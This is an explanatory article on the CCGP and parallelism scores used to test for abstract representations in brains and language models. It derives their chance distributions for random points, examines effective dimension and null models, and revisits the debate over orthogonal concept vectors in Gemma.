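# Null models and confounds for cross-condition generalization and parallelism scores in language models

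## What do the two scores measure, and how are they computed?

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) and the parallelism score (PS) measure how a brain area, or one layer of an artificial neural network, represents a variable. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) introduced both scores in neuroscience, in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. Unlike older methods, the scores distinguish activity that merely differs between the two values of a variable from activity that differs in the same way in every situation, so that a rule learned in some situations carries over to the rest. Neuroscientists call a variable abstract when the rule carries over. Researchers have since applied the scores to language models, for example in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026). But luck or the wording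 of the prompts can also produce a high score, so it helps to know how a score is computed when judging it.

### Activations, conditions and dichotomies

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. This list is the token's activation at that layer, and it defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. Neuroscientists similarly represent the firing rates of N neurons as a point in N dimensions.

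A linear classifier divides such a space in two with a flat boundary. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Training sets the weights and the threshold so that the two classes fall on opposite sides of the boundary. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear classifiers on the layers of 25 language models. For English, accuracy on inflectional features such as plural and past tense stayed at about 0.9 to 1.0 from the first layer to the last. Successful decoding of a variable like tense is therefore nearly guaranteed, and we learn little from it about how a layer arranges the variable.

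Tense and number, for example, each have two values, which makes four conditions: present singular ("the dog barks"), past singular ("the dog barked"), present plural ("the dogs bark") and past plural ("the dogs barked"). A researcher writes many sentences for each condition, records the activation for each sentence at a fixed position, such as the last token, and averages the activations within each condition to get that condition's centroid.

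A dichotomy divides the conditions into two equal groups. Four conditions allow three dichotomies: tense, number, and the exclusive-or (XOR) of tense and number, which groups present singular with past plural, and past singular with present plural. The XOR is not a named grammatical category, but it is still a binary variable that a classifier can be trained on.

### Holding out sentences or holding out conditions

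Ordinary cross-validated decoding splits the sentences at random, so the classifier is tested on new sentences from the same four conditions it was trained on. Computing CCGP requires splitting by condition instead, for example by training a tense classifier only on singular sentences and testing it on plural ones.

Decoding can be perfect while CCGP is at chance. Suppose a layer gives each condition its own direction, with present singular at (1, 0, 0, 0), past singular at (0, 1, 0, 0), present plural at (0, 0, 1, 0) and past plural at (0, 0, 0, 1), and a little noise around each. The weights (−1, 1, −1, 1) separate past from present without error, and other patterns of plus and minus one do the same for number and for the XOR of the two. If a tense classifier is trained only on the singular sentences, its weights are the difference between the two singular centroids, (−1, 1, 0, 0), and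 its threshold is 0. Both plural centroids then produce a weighted sum of exactly 0, which puts them on the boundary, so noise decides which side each plural sentence falls on and accuracy is 50%.

The opposite case is a factorized geometry, in which each variable shifts the activation by the same vector whatever the other variables are. For tense and number one can write each centroid as

centroid = m + t·a + n·b

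where m is the overall mean, t is −1 for present and +1 for past, n is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and a and b are fixed vectors. Going from present to past adds 2a in the singular and 2a in the plural. If a and b are at right angles, the four centroids form a rectangle, and a tense boundary learned on the singular side extends straight across the plural side.

Bernardi and colleagues describe two more arrangements. In the first, all conditions with the same value of a variable form one tight cluster, so CCGP for that variable is as high as it can be, but the layer encodes nothing else. In the second, the corners of the rectangle are bent out of the plane, which makes the XOR decodable too, while CCGP for the two original variables can stay high. On a flat rectangle, the XOR is not decodable because the two diagonals cross, so no straight boundary can separate them. They measure this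 flexibility with the shattering dimensionality, the average decoding accuracy over all balanced dichotomies.

Tense and grammatical aspect are candidates for a factorized geometry in language models. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports probes that decode tense and aspect from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms) of 1.0 and 0.98. The sentences form separate clusters when projected onto directions fitted to tense and to aspect, which shows that both variables are decodable. CCGP tests whether a tense direction fitted on sentences with one aspect also sorts sentences with other aspects by tense, which the clusters do not establish.

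### CCGP step by step

The standard recipe uses eight conditions, from three binary variables. Adding negation to tense and number would do. It then runs as follows:

1. Choose a dichotomy. There are 70 ways to pick four conditions out of eight, and each division turns up twice among them, so there are 35 balanced dichotomies.
2. Set aside one condition from each side, and train a linear classifier on the three that remain on each side.
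3. Measure its accuracy on the two conditions set aside.
4. Repeat this for all 4 × 4 = 16 choices of the pair set aside, and average the 16 accuracies.

Only three of the 35 dichotomies correspond to tense, number and negation. Researchers usually compute the scores for all 35 because they do not know beforehand which groupings a brain area or a layer represents. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024) follow this procedure exactly in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*.

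The number of training conditions varies between studies. The original definition allows one, two or three on each side of the dichotomy, and Bernardi and colleagues note that generalization is typically better with larger training sets. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) train on two conditions per side, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 splits.

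The choice of splits matters much more in a 2×2 design, and there are two conventions, both described in the documentation of Decodanda, a software package for decoding analyses. By default, the package uses only matched splits, which keep the other variable fixed within each training pair. For tense, one trains on present singular against past singular and tests on the two plural conditions, then swaps the roles, which makes two splits. The alternative is to use all four splits by adding the two diagonal ones, such as training on present singular against past plural and testing on present plural against past singular.

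Diagonal splits can fail even when the four centroids form a perfect rectangle. Suppose their mean is at the origin and the tense direction a is perpendicular to the number direction b. Training a tense classifier on present singular (−a − b) against past plural (a + b) gives a weight vector along a + b. The test condition past singular is at a − b, and its dot product with a + b is |a|² − |b|². If tense separates the centroids more widely than number does, this is positive and the classifier is right. If number separates them more widely, the classifier gets every test condition wrong, because it has mostly learned number. CCGP for the weaker variable is then (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5, since the two diagonal splits score 0 and the other two score 1.

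Eight conditions with three training conditions per side do not have this problem. Three corners of one face of a box and three corners of the opposite face always include at least two directly facing pairs. The shortest line between the two training groups therefore runs along the variable of interest, and a maximum-margin classifier (one that places its boundary as far as possible from both groups) always finds the right direction. With two training conditions per side, 4 of the 36 splits can go wrong because they use diagonally opposite edges of the box. The table gives the CCGP for the weakest variable of a perfect rectangle or box when noise is negligible.

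| Design | Training conditions per side | Splits | CCGP of the weakest variable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2×2, matched splits only | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2×2, all splits | 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 2×2×2 | 3 | 16 | 1.00 |
| 2×2×2 | 2 | 36 | 0.89 |

So a CCGP value means little until one knows which splits went into it.

CCGP can also fall well below 0.5, which is a sign of structure other than the one being tested. On the same rectangle, a classifier trained to decode the XOR from two conditions gets every answer wrong on the other two, because the XOR labels are reversed along the direction it learned. Wójcik and colleagues found the converse in a simulated population that encoded only the XOR of colour and shape. Classifiers for colour and for shape scored below chance on the conditions they had not seen.

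### The parallelism score

PS needs no classifier. It uses only the centroids. Take a dichotomy of eight conditions, and pair each of the four conditions on one side with a partner on the other. For each pair, the coding direction is the vector from one centroid to the other, scaled to length 1:

vᵢ = (f(pᵢ) − f(qᵢ)) / |f(pᵢ) − f(qᵢ)|

Here f(pᵢ) is the centroid of the i-th condition on the positive side and f(qᵢ) that of its partner on the negative side. Four directions make six pairs of directions. Average the cosines of the six angles between them, and take the largest average that any pairing of the conditions gives:

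PS = max over pairings of (1/6) · Σ vᵢ · vⱼ, summed over i < j

A score of 1 means all four directions are parallel, and 0 means they are, on average, at right angles. There are 4! = 24 ways to pair four conditions with four others. A 2×2 design has two pairings, each with a single cosine.

Bernardi and colleagues take the maximum over pairings because they do not want to assume that they know the correct one. In their experiment, the directions could line up better when one pairs conditions that share a reward, even though pairing conditions that share an image might seem more natural. Likewise, the computation does not assume that singular should be paired with singular in the grammatical example, although that pairing looks obvious. The drawback is that the number of pairings grows very quickly with the number of conditions, and sixteen conditions already allow 8! = 40,320 pairings.

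On a factorized 2×2 geometry, PS is 1 for both tense and number. It is −1 for their XOR, because the two coding directions are exactly opposite under either pairing.

### Why parallel directions are not enough

High PS usually goes with high CCGP, but it does not guarantee it. The clearest counterexample is a parallelogram. Suppose present singular is at (0, 0), past singular is at (2, 0), and the plural adds (1.5, 1), which puts present plural at (1.5, 1) and past plural at (3.5, 1). The geometry is factorized, and PS is 1 for both variables. Ordinary decoding of tense is perfect because a slanted line separates present from past. But a classifier trained on the singular centroids puts its boundary at x = 1, and both plural conditions fall on the past side, so it labels every plural sentence "past" and gets half of them right. Training on the plural and testing on the singular also gives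 50%, and the same happens with number. CCGP with matched splits is therefore 0.5 for both variables, even though PS is at its maximum. This happens because the shift for number has a large component along the shift for tense. High CCGP requires the two shifts to be close to orthogonal.

In a trapezoid, the coding directions are parallel but very different in length. For example, the singular centroids could be at (−4, 0) and (4, 0) and the plural ones at (−0.25, 3) and (0.25, 3), with noise of standard deviation 1 in each direction. PS for tense is again 1. A boundary fitted to the singular centroids classifies only about 60% of the plural sentences correctly, because the two plural conditions almost overlap. A boundary fitted to the plural centroids classifies nearly all the singular sentences correctly, so the average accuracy is near 0.8, which hides the poor result on plural sentences.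 PS for number is about −0.2, which shows that the centroids don't form a parallelogram.

Noise can also make cross-condition generalization poor even when PS is high. PS depends only on the centroids, but a classifier trained on individual sentences is also affected by how they scatter around those centroids. If the scatter is elongated at an angle to the line between the centroids, the best boundary for the training conditions tilts to fit it, and the weight vector no longer points from one centroid to the other. The tilted boundary may then misclassify sentences from the held-out conditions, even if the vectors between centroids are perfectly parallel.

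### The experiment behind the scores

Bernardi and colleagues developed the scores for a task with a hidden variable. On each trial, one of two monkeys held down a button and saw one of four familiar images. The correct action was to release the button for two of the images and to keep holding it for the other two. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials the context switched without warning, and the correct action for every image reversed. The analysed trials had no visual cue to the context, so the monkeys had to infer it from recent trials. After a switch they responded incorrectly to the first image, then performed above chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context, which showed that they had inferred the switch.

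Context, action and reward value make eight conditions. The team recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex and 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Since they recorded relatively few of these at the same time, they assembled artificial trials by drawing each neuron's spike count from a random trial of the same condition. (A researcher can read all the units of a language model at once and needs no such step.)

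Just before the monkey could react to a new image, most of the 35 dichotomies were decodable in all three areas, but few had a CCGP above the chance range. Context and the value of the previous trial were above it in every area. The previous action was above it in the two cortical areas but not in the hippocampus, where it was still decodable. Decoding and CCGP differed most after the image appeared. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, decoding accuracy for context was then about 0.9, while CCGP was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the image, decoding accuracy was also about 0.9, but CCGP was about 0.8.

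Fascianelli and colleagues found the same dissociation when they compared two monkeys that performed a rule-based task equally well. While the cue was on the screen, one animal's prefrontal neurons represented the cue's shape in an abstract format, whereas the rule was decodable but its CCGP was at chance. In the other animal, only the rule was represented in an abstract format.

The link to behaviour is less secure. Bernardi and colleagues found that CCGP for context fell significantly on error trials in all three areas, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the prefrontal area and 0.065 in the cingulate area. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 respectively, but not significantly. In the two cortical areas, the drops in decoding accuracy are nearly as large as those in CCGP, and their estimates are about three times as noisy. The data therefore support a relation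 between CCGP and errors, but they do not show that decoding accuracy is unrelated to errors.

CCGP also measures how well a classifier generalizes, not how well the animal does. The monkeys had met all eight conditions many times, and the held-out ones were new only to the decoder. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the decoder is a good proxy for behaviour in situations that are new to the animal. A language model has likewise read millions of past-tense plurals, so holding them out makes them new only to the decoder.

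They call a variable abstract when its CCGP differs significantly from the CCGP of conditions placed at random locations, and they likewise compare PS with that of a random representation. The benchmark is a distribution, which they estimated with null models and also applied to a small network trained on handwritten digits. For CCGP, the distribution centres on 0.5, but eight randomly placed points will seldom give exactly 0.5, so a value of 0.6 is evidence of abstraction only if random placements rarely reach it.

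## How can random points in a high-dimensional space score above chance?

Randomly placed points often reach a CCGP of 0.6. With four conditions and little noise, more than a quarter of all random arrangements reach 0.75, and adding dimensions or trials does not make this rarer. By contrast, the PS of random points stays close to zero in a space with thousands of equally used dimensions. Both results follow from the definitions of the scores, as derived below using elementary probability.

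### Four conditions, six distances

In the 2×2 design of tense and number, if there is so little noise that every sentence lies very close to its condition's centroid, a classifier trained on two conditions puts its boundary halfway between their centroids, perpendicular to the line joining them. It therefore assigns each test sentence to the nearer training centroid.

Train a tense classifier on present singular against past singular, for example, and test it on past plural. The answer is right if past plural lies closer to past singular than to present singular. In other words, a within-class distance (between two conditions on the same side of the dichotomy) has to be shorter than a between-class distance. Four points have six distances, of which two are within-class and four are between-class. The four splits have two test conditions each, which makes eight comparisons, and each within-class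 distance meets each between-class distance exactly once. So

CCGP (all splits) = (comparisons in which the within-class distance is shorter) / 8

Matched splits leave four of these comparisons, all between the two within-class distances and the two diagonals. The diagonals join conditions that differ in both tense and number.

If the four centroids are placed at random on a sphere of radius 1 in D dimensions, the cosine between any two of them is typically about 1/√D in size (*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, 2025). In high dimensions, all six distances are therefore close to √2, with small random deviations. These deviations are effectively independent, even though they come from only four points, so every ranking of the six distances is equally likely.

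CCGP is exactly 1 when the two within-class distances are the two shortest. There are 15 ways to pick two distances out of six, so this happens with probability 1/15. Counting the other rankings in the same way gives the whole distribution:

| CCGP | Probability, all splits | Probability, matched splits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/15 | 1/6 |
| 0.125 | 1/15 | – |
| 0.25 | 2/15 | 1/6 |
| 0.375 | 2/15 | – |
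| 0.5 | 3/15 | 2/6 |
| 0.625 | 2/15 | – |
| 0.75 | 2/15 | 1/6 |
| 0.875 | 1/15 | – |
| 1 | 1/15 | 1/6 |

The mean is 0.5 in both columns, but the standard deviation is 0.27 with all splits and 0.32 with matched splits. A score of at least 0.75 has probability 4/15 with all splits and 1/3 with matched splits. Even a perfect score has probability 1/15, or 6.7%, so it is not significant at the 5% level. Low scores are as likely as high ones, so a CCGP near 0 can also arise by chance.

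The exact numbers depend slightly on how the random points are drawn. Bernardi and colleagues draw their random centroids from a Gaussian distribution, so the centroids also vary in distance from the origin. A condition near the origin is relatively close to all the others, so any two distances that share a condition have a correlation of 1/4. The two within-class distances share no condition, so they are less likely to be the two shortest. The probability of a perfect score therefore falls to about 0.036 with all splits and 0.11 with matched splits, and the all-splits standard deviation falls to 0.23. These figures also don't depend on D, as long as D is large.

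### The score of a perfect square

The distance rule also gives the score of an ideal factorized geometry. Suppose the centroids form a square with sides of length 1. For tense, both within-class distances are 1. Two of the between-class distances are also 1, and the other two, the diagonals, are 1.41. The within-class distance is shorter in the four comparisons with the diagonals and equal in the four comparisons with the sides. Noise breaks the ties, so each counts as one half, and all-splits CCGP is (4 + 2)/8 = 0.75. The same holds for number. Matched splits use only the comparisons with the diagonals, so their CCGP is 1 for both variables. For the XOR, the within-class distances are the diagonals, which are longer than every between-class distance, so the score is 0.

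With all splits, a perfect square scores 0.75 on tense, but 4 out of 15 random arrangements score at least as high. Matched splits separate a square from random arrangements more clearly, particularly when tense and number are considered together. Both variables score 1 only if the two diagonals are the longest of the six distances between the points, which happens by chance with probability 1/15.

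With four conditions, the all-splits scores of the three dichotomies also always average 0.5. Suppose a classifier trains on conditions p and n and is tested on a third condition, t. One dichotomy puts t on the same side as p, and another puts it on the same side as n. The classifier has the same boundary for both, so it is right about each sentence from t under exactly one of them, and the two accuracies add up to 1. There are 12 choices of training pair and test condition, and they account for all 24 accuracies that go into the three scores. The 24 accuracies therefore sum to 12, whatever the geometry and however large the noise. For example, the three scores are 0.75, 0.75 and 0 for the square, and 1, 0.5 and 0 for a rectangle with one longer side.

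A high all-splits score for tense therefore always comes with a low score for number, the XOR, or both. If tense scores 1, the other two scores must add up to 0.5. A researcher who reports that tense "generalizes" while the XOR "does not" is reporting a single fact, which follows partly from this constraint on the scores.

### Why more dimensions and more trials do not help

With more dimensions, the six distances between the four centroids become more similar relative to their size. But some are still shorter than others, and CCGP depends only on which distance is shorter. Using more sentences locates the centroids more precisely, which makes the classifier's result more reliable but doesn't change it. Because the relevant sample size is the number of conditions, a lucky arrangement of four centroids gives a high score with ten thousand sentences just as it does with a hundred.

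Noise within conditions does reduce the role of luck. Let R be the distance of the centroids from their common mean, let L be the typical length of the vector from a centroid to one of its sentences, and let the noise be equally strong in all directions. For random centroids on a sphere, the accuracy of one comparison is then

accuracy = Φ(z · R/L)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is a standard normal number that depends only on where the centroids happen to lie. When L is much smaller than R, each comparison comes out near 0 or near 1. When the two are equal, the standard deviation of all-splits CCGP is 0.17 instead of 0.27. It falls to 0.11 when L is twice R and to 0.05 when L is five times R.

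Ordinary decoding accuracy does not show which of these cases applies. In 4,096 dimensions, noise with L = 5R has a standard deviation of only 0.08R along any one line, while two centroids lie 1.41R apart, so a classifier separates them without error. But a random third centroid lies only about 0.016R from the boundary between them. The noise is about five times that distance, so points around the third centroid fall on both sides of the boundary. Two experiments can therefore both report perfect decoding even though the chance range of CCGP is five times as wide in one of them. Prompts built from a single template, with only a few words changed, can have a small L and would then have the wider chance range.

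With eight conditions, the CCGP of random points still varies widely around chance. Training on three conditions per side gives 32 test results from the 16 splits, but these all depend on the same 28 distances between eight points, so many of them rise and fall together. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere with little noise, the maximum-margin boundary depends on the dot products between the training centroids and the test centroid, with a small correction for how tightly each training group clusters. Adding up the correlations among the 32 results on that basis gives a standard deviation of about 0.19 for CCGP, so a score of 0.6 is only about half a standard deviation above chance.

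Decoding accuracy cannot rule out an artefact of high dimensionality, although Zeng and Wang report it alongside the two geometric scores for that purpose. They use eight conditions and all 35 dichotomies, and eight random points in thousands of dimensions are decodable under every one of those dichotomies, whatever their CCGP.

### The parallelism score of random points

PS averages the cosines between coding directions, so for random points it shrinks toward zero as dimensions are added. With eight random centroids and one fixed pairing across a dichotomy, the four coding directions come from separate pairs of points, so they are independent random directions. The cosine between any two has mean 0 and variance 1/D. The six cosines are uncorrelated, so their average has standard deviation 1/√(6D).

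PS then takes the best of the 24 pairings, which pushes the average above zero. The size of this push comes from expanding the dot products. Each coding direction is a difference between two nearly orthogonal unit vectors, so it has length √2 before scaling, and the average cosine is approximately

(S + M) / 12

Here M is the sum of the four dot products between partners, and S collects all the other terms and is the same for every pairing. The four dot products are independent, each with standard deviation 1/√D, so M has standard deviation 2/√D. The largest of 24 independent normal draws lies on average 1.95 standard deviations above the mean. The 24 values of M are positively correlated because many pairings have partners in common, and this can only lower that average. Choosing the best pairing therefore raises the mean of PS by at most 1.95 × 2/(12√D), or about 0.33/√D, and leaves the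 spread almost unchanged.

With four conditions, there are two pairings, each with a single cosine. The same expansion gives a mean of 0.40/√D and a standard deviation of 0.92/√D. The table compares D = 4,096, the width of Llama-3-8B, with D = 10.

| Conditions | D | Mean PS of random points | Standard deviation | Mean plus two standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 4,096 | up to 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
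| 8 | 10 | up to 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The normal approximation is rough at D = 10, but the difference between low and high dimensions is still clear. Four random points in ten dimensions can score 0.7, while a PS of just 0.1 would be far outside the chance range if a layer spread its activations evenly over 4,096 dimensions.

PS also provides an easy check on CCGP. If four conditions in thousands of evenly used dimensions have a CCGP of 1 and a PS of 0.02, the within-class distances are only slightly shorter than the others, as they would be in a lucky arrangement of random points. A square has the same matched-splits CCGP but a PS of 1.

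### Effective dimension

Activations do not spread evenly, so the number of coordinates is the wrong D to put into these formulas. Suppose the random positions follow a distribution whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, each being the variance along one direction. The dot product of two such random vectors has variance Σλᵢ², and the squared length of each vector is about Σλᵢ. The cosine between them therefore has a variance of about Σλᵢ²/(Σλᵢ)², which is 1/D for

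D_eff = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The effective dimension is the participation ratio of the covariance eigenvalues. If all 4,096 directions have the same variance, it equals 4,096. If one direction carries half the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally, it is about 4. In the second case, the standard deviation of PS for eight random conditions rises from 0.006 to about 0.2, and choosing the best pairing can raise the mean by as much as 0.16. A PS of 0.5 would then lie within two standard deviations of the random mean.

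CCGP is much less sensitive to uneven variance, which makes the lengths of random vectors and the dot products between them more variable in the same proportion. The correlation between distances that share a condition stays at 1/4, and the null distribution for Gaussian points keeps its shape until only a few directions have substantial variance. Low effective dimension therefore mostly inflates PS, while CCGP is unreliable at any dimension when there are few conditions and little noise.

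A measurement of D_eff for one layer does not carry over to the next. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, which applies a theory from vision research to Llama-3-8B, finds that the geometric properties of its concept representations vary across layers. Geometry also differs between models. *Representational Capacity* (2026) estimates how far the token embeddings of dozens of open models depart from orthogonality. These embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, start training as nearly orthogonal random vectors. After training, they are still nearly orthogonal in one class of models but not in another. Larger cosines may also serve a function. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models align related features because overlapping directions let the features share information.

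The estimate also depends on which activations are used. Eight centroids span at most seven dimensions around their mean, so a participation ratio computed from them cannot exceed 7, even if the conditions lie at random in thousands of dimensions. The eigenvalues have to be computed from activations on a much larger and more varied set of texts. But if the texts are too varied, their activations also vary along directions in which the experiment's conditions never differ, which makes D_eff too high for the comparison.

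### Difference vectors that share an endpoint

The calculation for PS relied on using each condition in only one pair. Without that restriction, random points produce substantial cosines in any number of dimensions. Let a, b and c be three nearly orthogonal unit vectors, and compare the differences a − c and b − c. Their dot product is

(a − c) · (b − c) = a·b − a·c − c·b + c·c ≈ 1

Both differences have length √2, so the cosine between them is 1/2 and the angle is 60 degrees. This alignment comes entirely from the vector c, which appears in both differences.

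Difference vectors share an endpoint whenever a researcher subtracts one neutral prompt from several others to test whether the results are parallel. Some also share an endpoint when someone skips the pairing step of PS and averages over every possible difference across a dichotomy. Four conditions on each side give 16 difference vectors and 120 pairs of them, and 48 of these pairs share an endpoint. For random points, those 48 pairs have an expected cosine of about 0.5 and the rest about zero, so the average is 48 × 0.5/120 = 0.2. The expected average is near zero for any single pairing that uses each condition once.

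An endpoint can also appear with opposite signs in the two vectors being compared. If a and b are orthogonal and have equal length, the cosine between b − a and a is −0.71, because b − a contains a with a minus sign. One side in a dispute about language models in effect used this value as a baseline.

### Orthogonal concepts in Gemma

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied unembeddings, the vectors that a model compares with its final activation to score each possible next token. They wanted a vector for each category, such as animal or mammal, that changes the category's probability without affecting anything else. For example, raising the probability of "animal" should not change the odds of mammal against bird. They proved from this requirement that the animal vector must be orthogonal to the difference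 between the mammal and animal vectors. They also represented a set of categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as the polytope with the category vectors at its corners.

They tested the theory on Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. They used 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They found the predicted orthogonality, and results for Llama-3-8B were largely similar.

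Before measuring any angle, they whitened the vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

where γ(y) is the unembedding of token y. Whitening subtracts the mean and rescales the space so that the variance over the vocabulary is the same in every direction. In terms of effective dimension, it raises D_eff to its maximum of 2,048, where unrelated vectors have cosines of about 0.02.

That raised the suspicion that the orthogonality would appear for any categories. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reran the published code on categories such as one containing "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". The plots for these nonsense categories showed similar orthogonality and polytopes. So did a plot of joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies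 of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, generalized the argument and found the same geometry with a random, untrained unembedding matrix. They conclude that the published results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

They are right about the polytopes. Any four vectors in general position are the corners of a tetrahedron, and random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are almost always in general position. The size of the polytope may still carry information. A commenter on the post drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got polytopes, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. This would be expected if the vectors for words in a real category share a component, because the average of N orthogonal unit vectors has a length of only 1/√N, and a shared component makes it longer.

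The orthogonality is more complicated, because high dimension alone doesn't produce it. For two unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between "child minus parent" and "parent" is −0.71, as shown above, and not 0. The missing ingredient is that the child's words are a subset of the parent's. Suppose word vectors are orthogonal with length 1 and a category vector is the average of its words (Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimator). Take an example from Park's reply to the post, with a child category of "dog", "sandwich" and "running" and a parent that adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The dot product of the two averages is 3 × (1/3) × (1/6) = 1/6. The dot product of the parent with itself is 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6 as well. Subtracting one from the other gives

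parent · (child − parent) = 1/6 − 1/6 = 0

The difference is exactly orthogonal to the parent, even though the categories are meaningless. In a real vocabulary, 256,000 word vectors have to fit into 2,048 dimensions, so they are only nearly orthogonal and the result holds approximately.

Park conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised paper added several. The first assigns each category a random parent. Its cosines are clearly different from zero, which Park takes as evidence that high dimension does not explain the original result. But a random parent shares few words with the child, so the cosine should be strongly negative by construction, even for unrelated vectors. The baseline shows that it matters whether the child's words are a subset of the parent's, but it provides little evidence about meaning.

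The second baseline is better because it shuffles the unembeddings among the words, which destroys meaning but keeps the subsets. The shuffled vectors were also orthogonal, as the calculation predicts. When Park and colleagues then estimated parent and child from separate sets of words, the shuffled vectors were no longer orthogonal, but the original ones still were. In the worked example, using separate words would make the dot product of the two averages 0, and the cosine would fall to −0.58 with three words in one set and six in the other. The original vectors stay orthogonal because mammal words not used to estimate the animal vector still project onto it as strongly as other animal words do. Park and colleagues also projected held-out words directly onto category vectors, and the projections were close to the predicted value for the original unembeddings but not for the shuffled ones.

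The comparison with separate words shows that Gemma's unembeddings have a semantic component that random vectors lack. The original orthogonality plots could not have shown this difference. Park estimated vectors for joy and sadness from the word lists in the post and found a cosine of 0.22 between them, about ten times the typical value for random directions in 2,048 dimensions. The cosine between sadness and the difference "sadness minus joy" was 0.68, close to the 0.71 expected if the two emotion vectors were unrelated. The two emotions are therefore neither orthogonal in the sense of the theorem nor opposites in this space.

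The semantic component may not be specific to hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) built artificial word vectors from a single assumption, that words occur together less often the further apart they are in WordNet. Parents and children were orthogonal in these vectors, as they were in Gemma's. However, each category was estimated from 70% of its words, chosen independently for parent and child, so about 70% of a child's training words were also used for its parent, and the subset effect can still contribute. Their other test avoids this problem by comparing the main directions of variation among individual words with those that the co-occurrence model predicts. Gemma's unembeddings matched the prediction much better than vectors shuffled among the words did, and the conclusions were similar with and without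 whitening. The pattern is therefore neither pure chance nor a by-product of whitening, but simple co-occurrence statistics explain much of it.

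## Which null model tests which hypothesis?

The chance ranges derived above hold for points placed at random in an idealized space. For a real layer, a researcher estimates the chance range by altering the data so that some hypothesis of "no abstract structure" becomes true, recomputing the score, and repeating this hundreds of times. The choice of alteration determines which hypothesis is tested. Six alterations are in use or follow directly from published ones, and a score far outside the chance range produced by one can lie well inside the range produced by another.

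| Null model | What it preserves | What it destroys | What a score outside its range shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label shuffle | Every activation vector | The match between labels and vectors | For CCGP, only that the conditions differ |
| Shuffle per dimension | The spread of values in each dimension | The same, plus correlations between dimensions | The same |
| Isotropic geometric null | Total variance between centroids, shape of the noise | Positions of the centroids | The centroids are not random points spread evenly over all directions |
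| Permutation within conditions | Lengths of the centroids, distances within each condition | Alignment between conditions | Roughly the same as for the isotropic null |
| Covariance-matched null | Also the uneven spread of activations across directions | Positions of the centroids | The arrangement is more regular than the uneven spread explains |
| Factorized null | CCGP of the named variables | Every departure from a perfect box | The geometry is not a perfect box |

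### Shuffling the labels

A label shuffle keeps the activations fixed and randomly reassigns the sentence labels. Each shuffled "condition" is a mixture of all the real ones, so the centroids nearly coincide. The shuffle suits ordinary decoding, where the null hypothesis is that the activations carry no information about the variable. Zeng and Wang use it for decoding and switch to another null for CCGP, as do Fascianelli and colleagues.

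There is good reason to switch away from the label shuffle, which can make a random arrangement of points look significant. With four conditions, matched splits and 200 test sentences, shuffling the labels gives each answer a 50% chance of being correct, so the accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.25/200) = 0.035. A CCGP of 0.75 is then seven standard deviations above chance, with a p-value below 10⁻¹¹. Yet four random points with little noise score 0.75 or more one time in three. With 2,000 test sentences, the standard deviation falls to 0.011, and the same score is 22 standard deviations above chance. Two thirds of random arrangements score at least 0.75 or at most 0.25, and all of them would be significant under the label shuffle.

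In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested CCGP against a label shuffle alone. They recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in patients who used a joystick to chase prey across a screen. They trained a classifier to tell from the neurons whether the patient's avatar was on the left or the right, then tested it on activity sorted by the position of the prey. Accuracy was above the shuffled range for prey the patient went on to catch and below it for prey the patient passed over. They interpret the below-range accuracy as generalization along an inverted axis.

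Unrelated axes can produce both results. In a population of 35 neurons, about the average per patient, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of 1/√35 = 0.17. Suppose the noise is equal in all directions and a classifier trained on the prey itself would be right 90% of the time. With a well-placed threshold, the transferred classifier is then right Φ(1.28 × 0.17) = 59% of the time if the cosine is positive and 41% if it is negative. With 200 test samples, either value is 2.4 standard deviations from chance. The p-values for CCGP therefore add little to Chericoni and colleagues' other evidence for a shared code, such as a weak but significant similarity between individual neurons' maps of the avatar and of the chosen prey.

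When a study builds artificial trials by resampling real ones, it also matters whether shuffling comes before or after resampling. Bernardi and colleagues shuffle the real trials first and then resample. For decoding, Fascianelli and colleagues make 100 artificial trials per condition from as few as five real ones, then shuffle labels among the artificial trials. Shuffling after resampling makes the width of the chance range depend partly on how many artificial trials the researcher makes. Prompts that differ only in a name or a number raise the same problem, because shuffling them individually treats near-copies as independent evidence.

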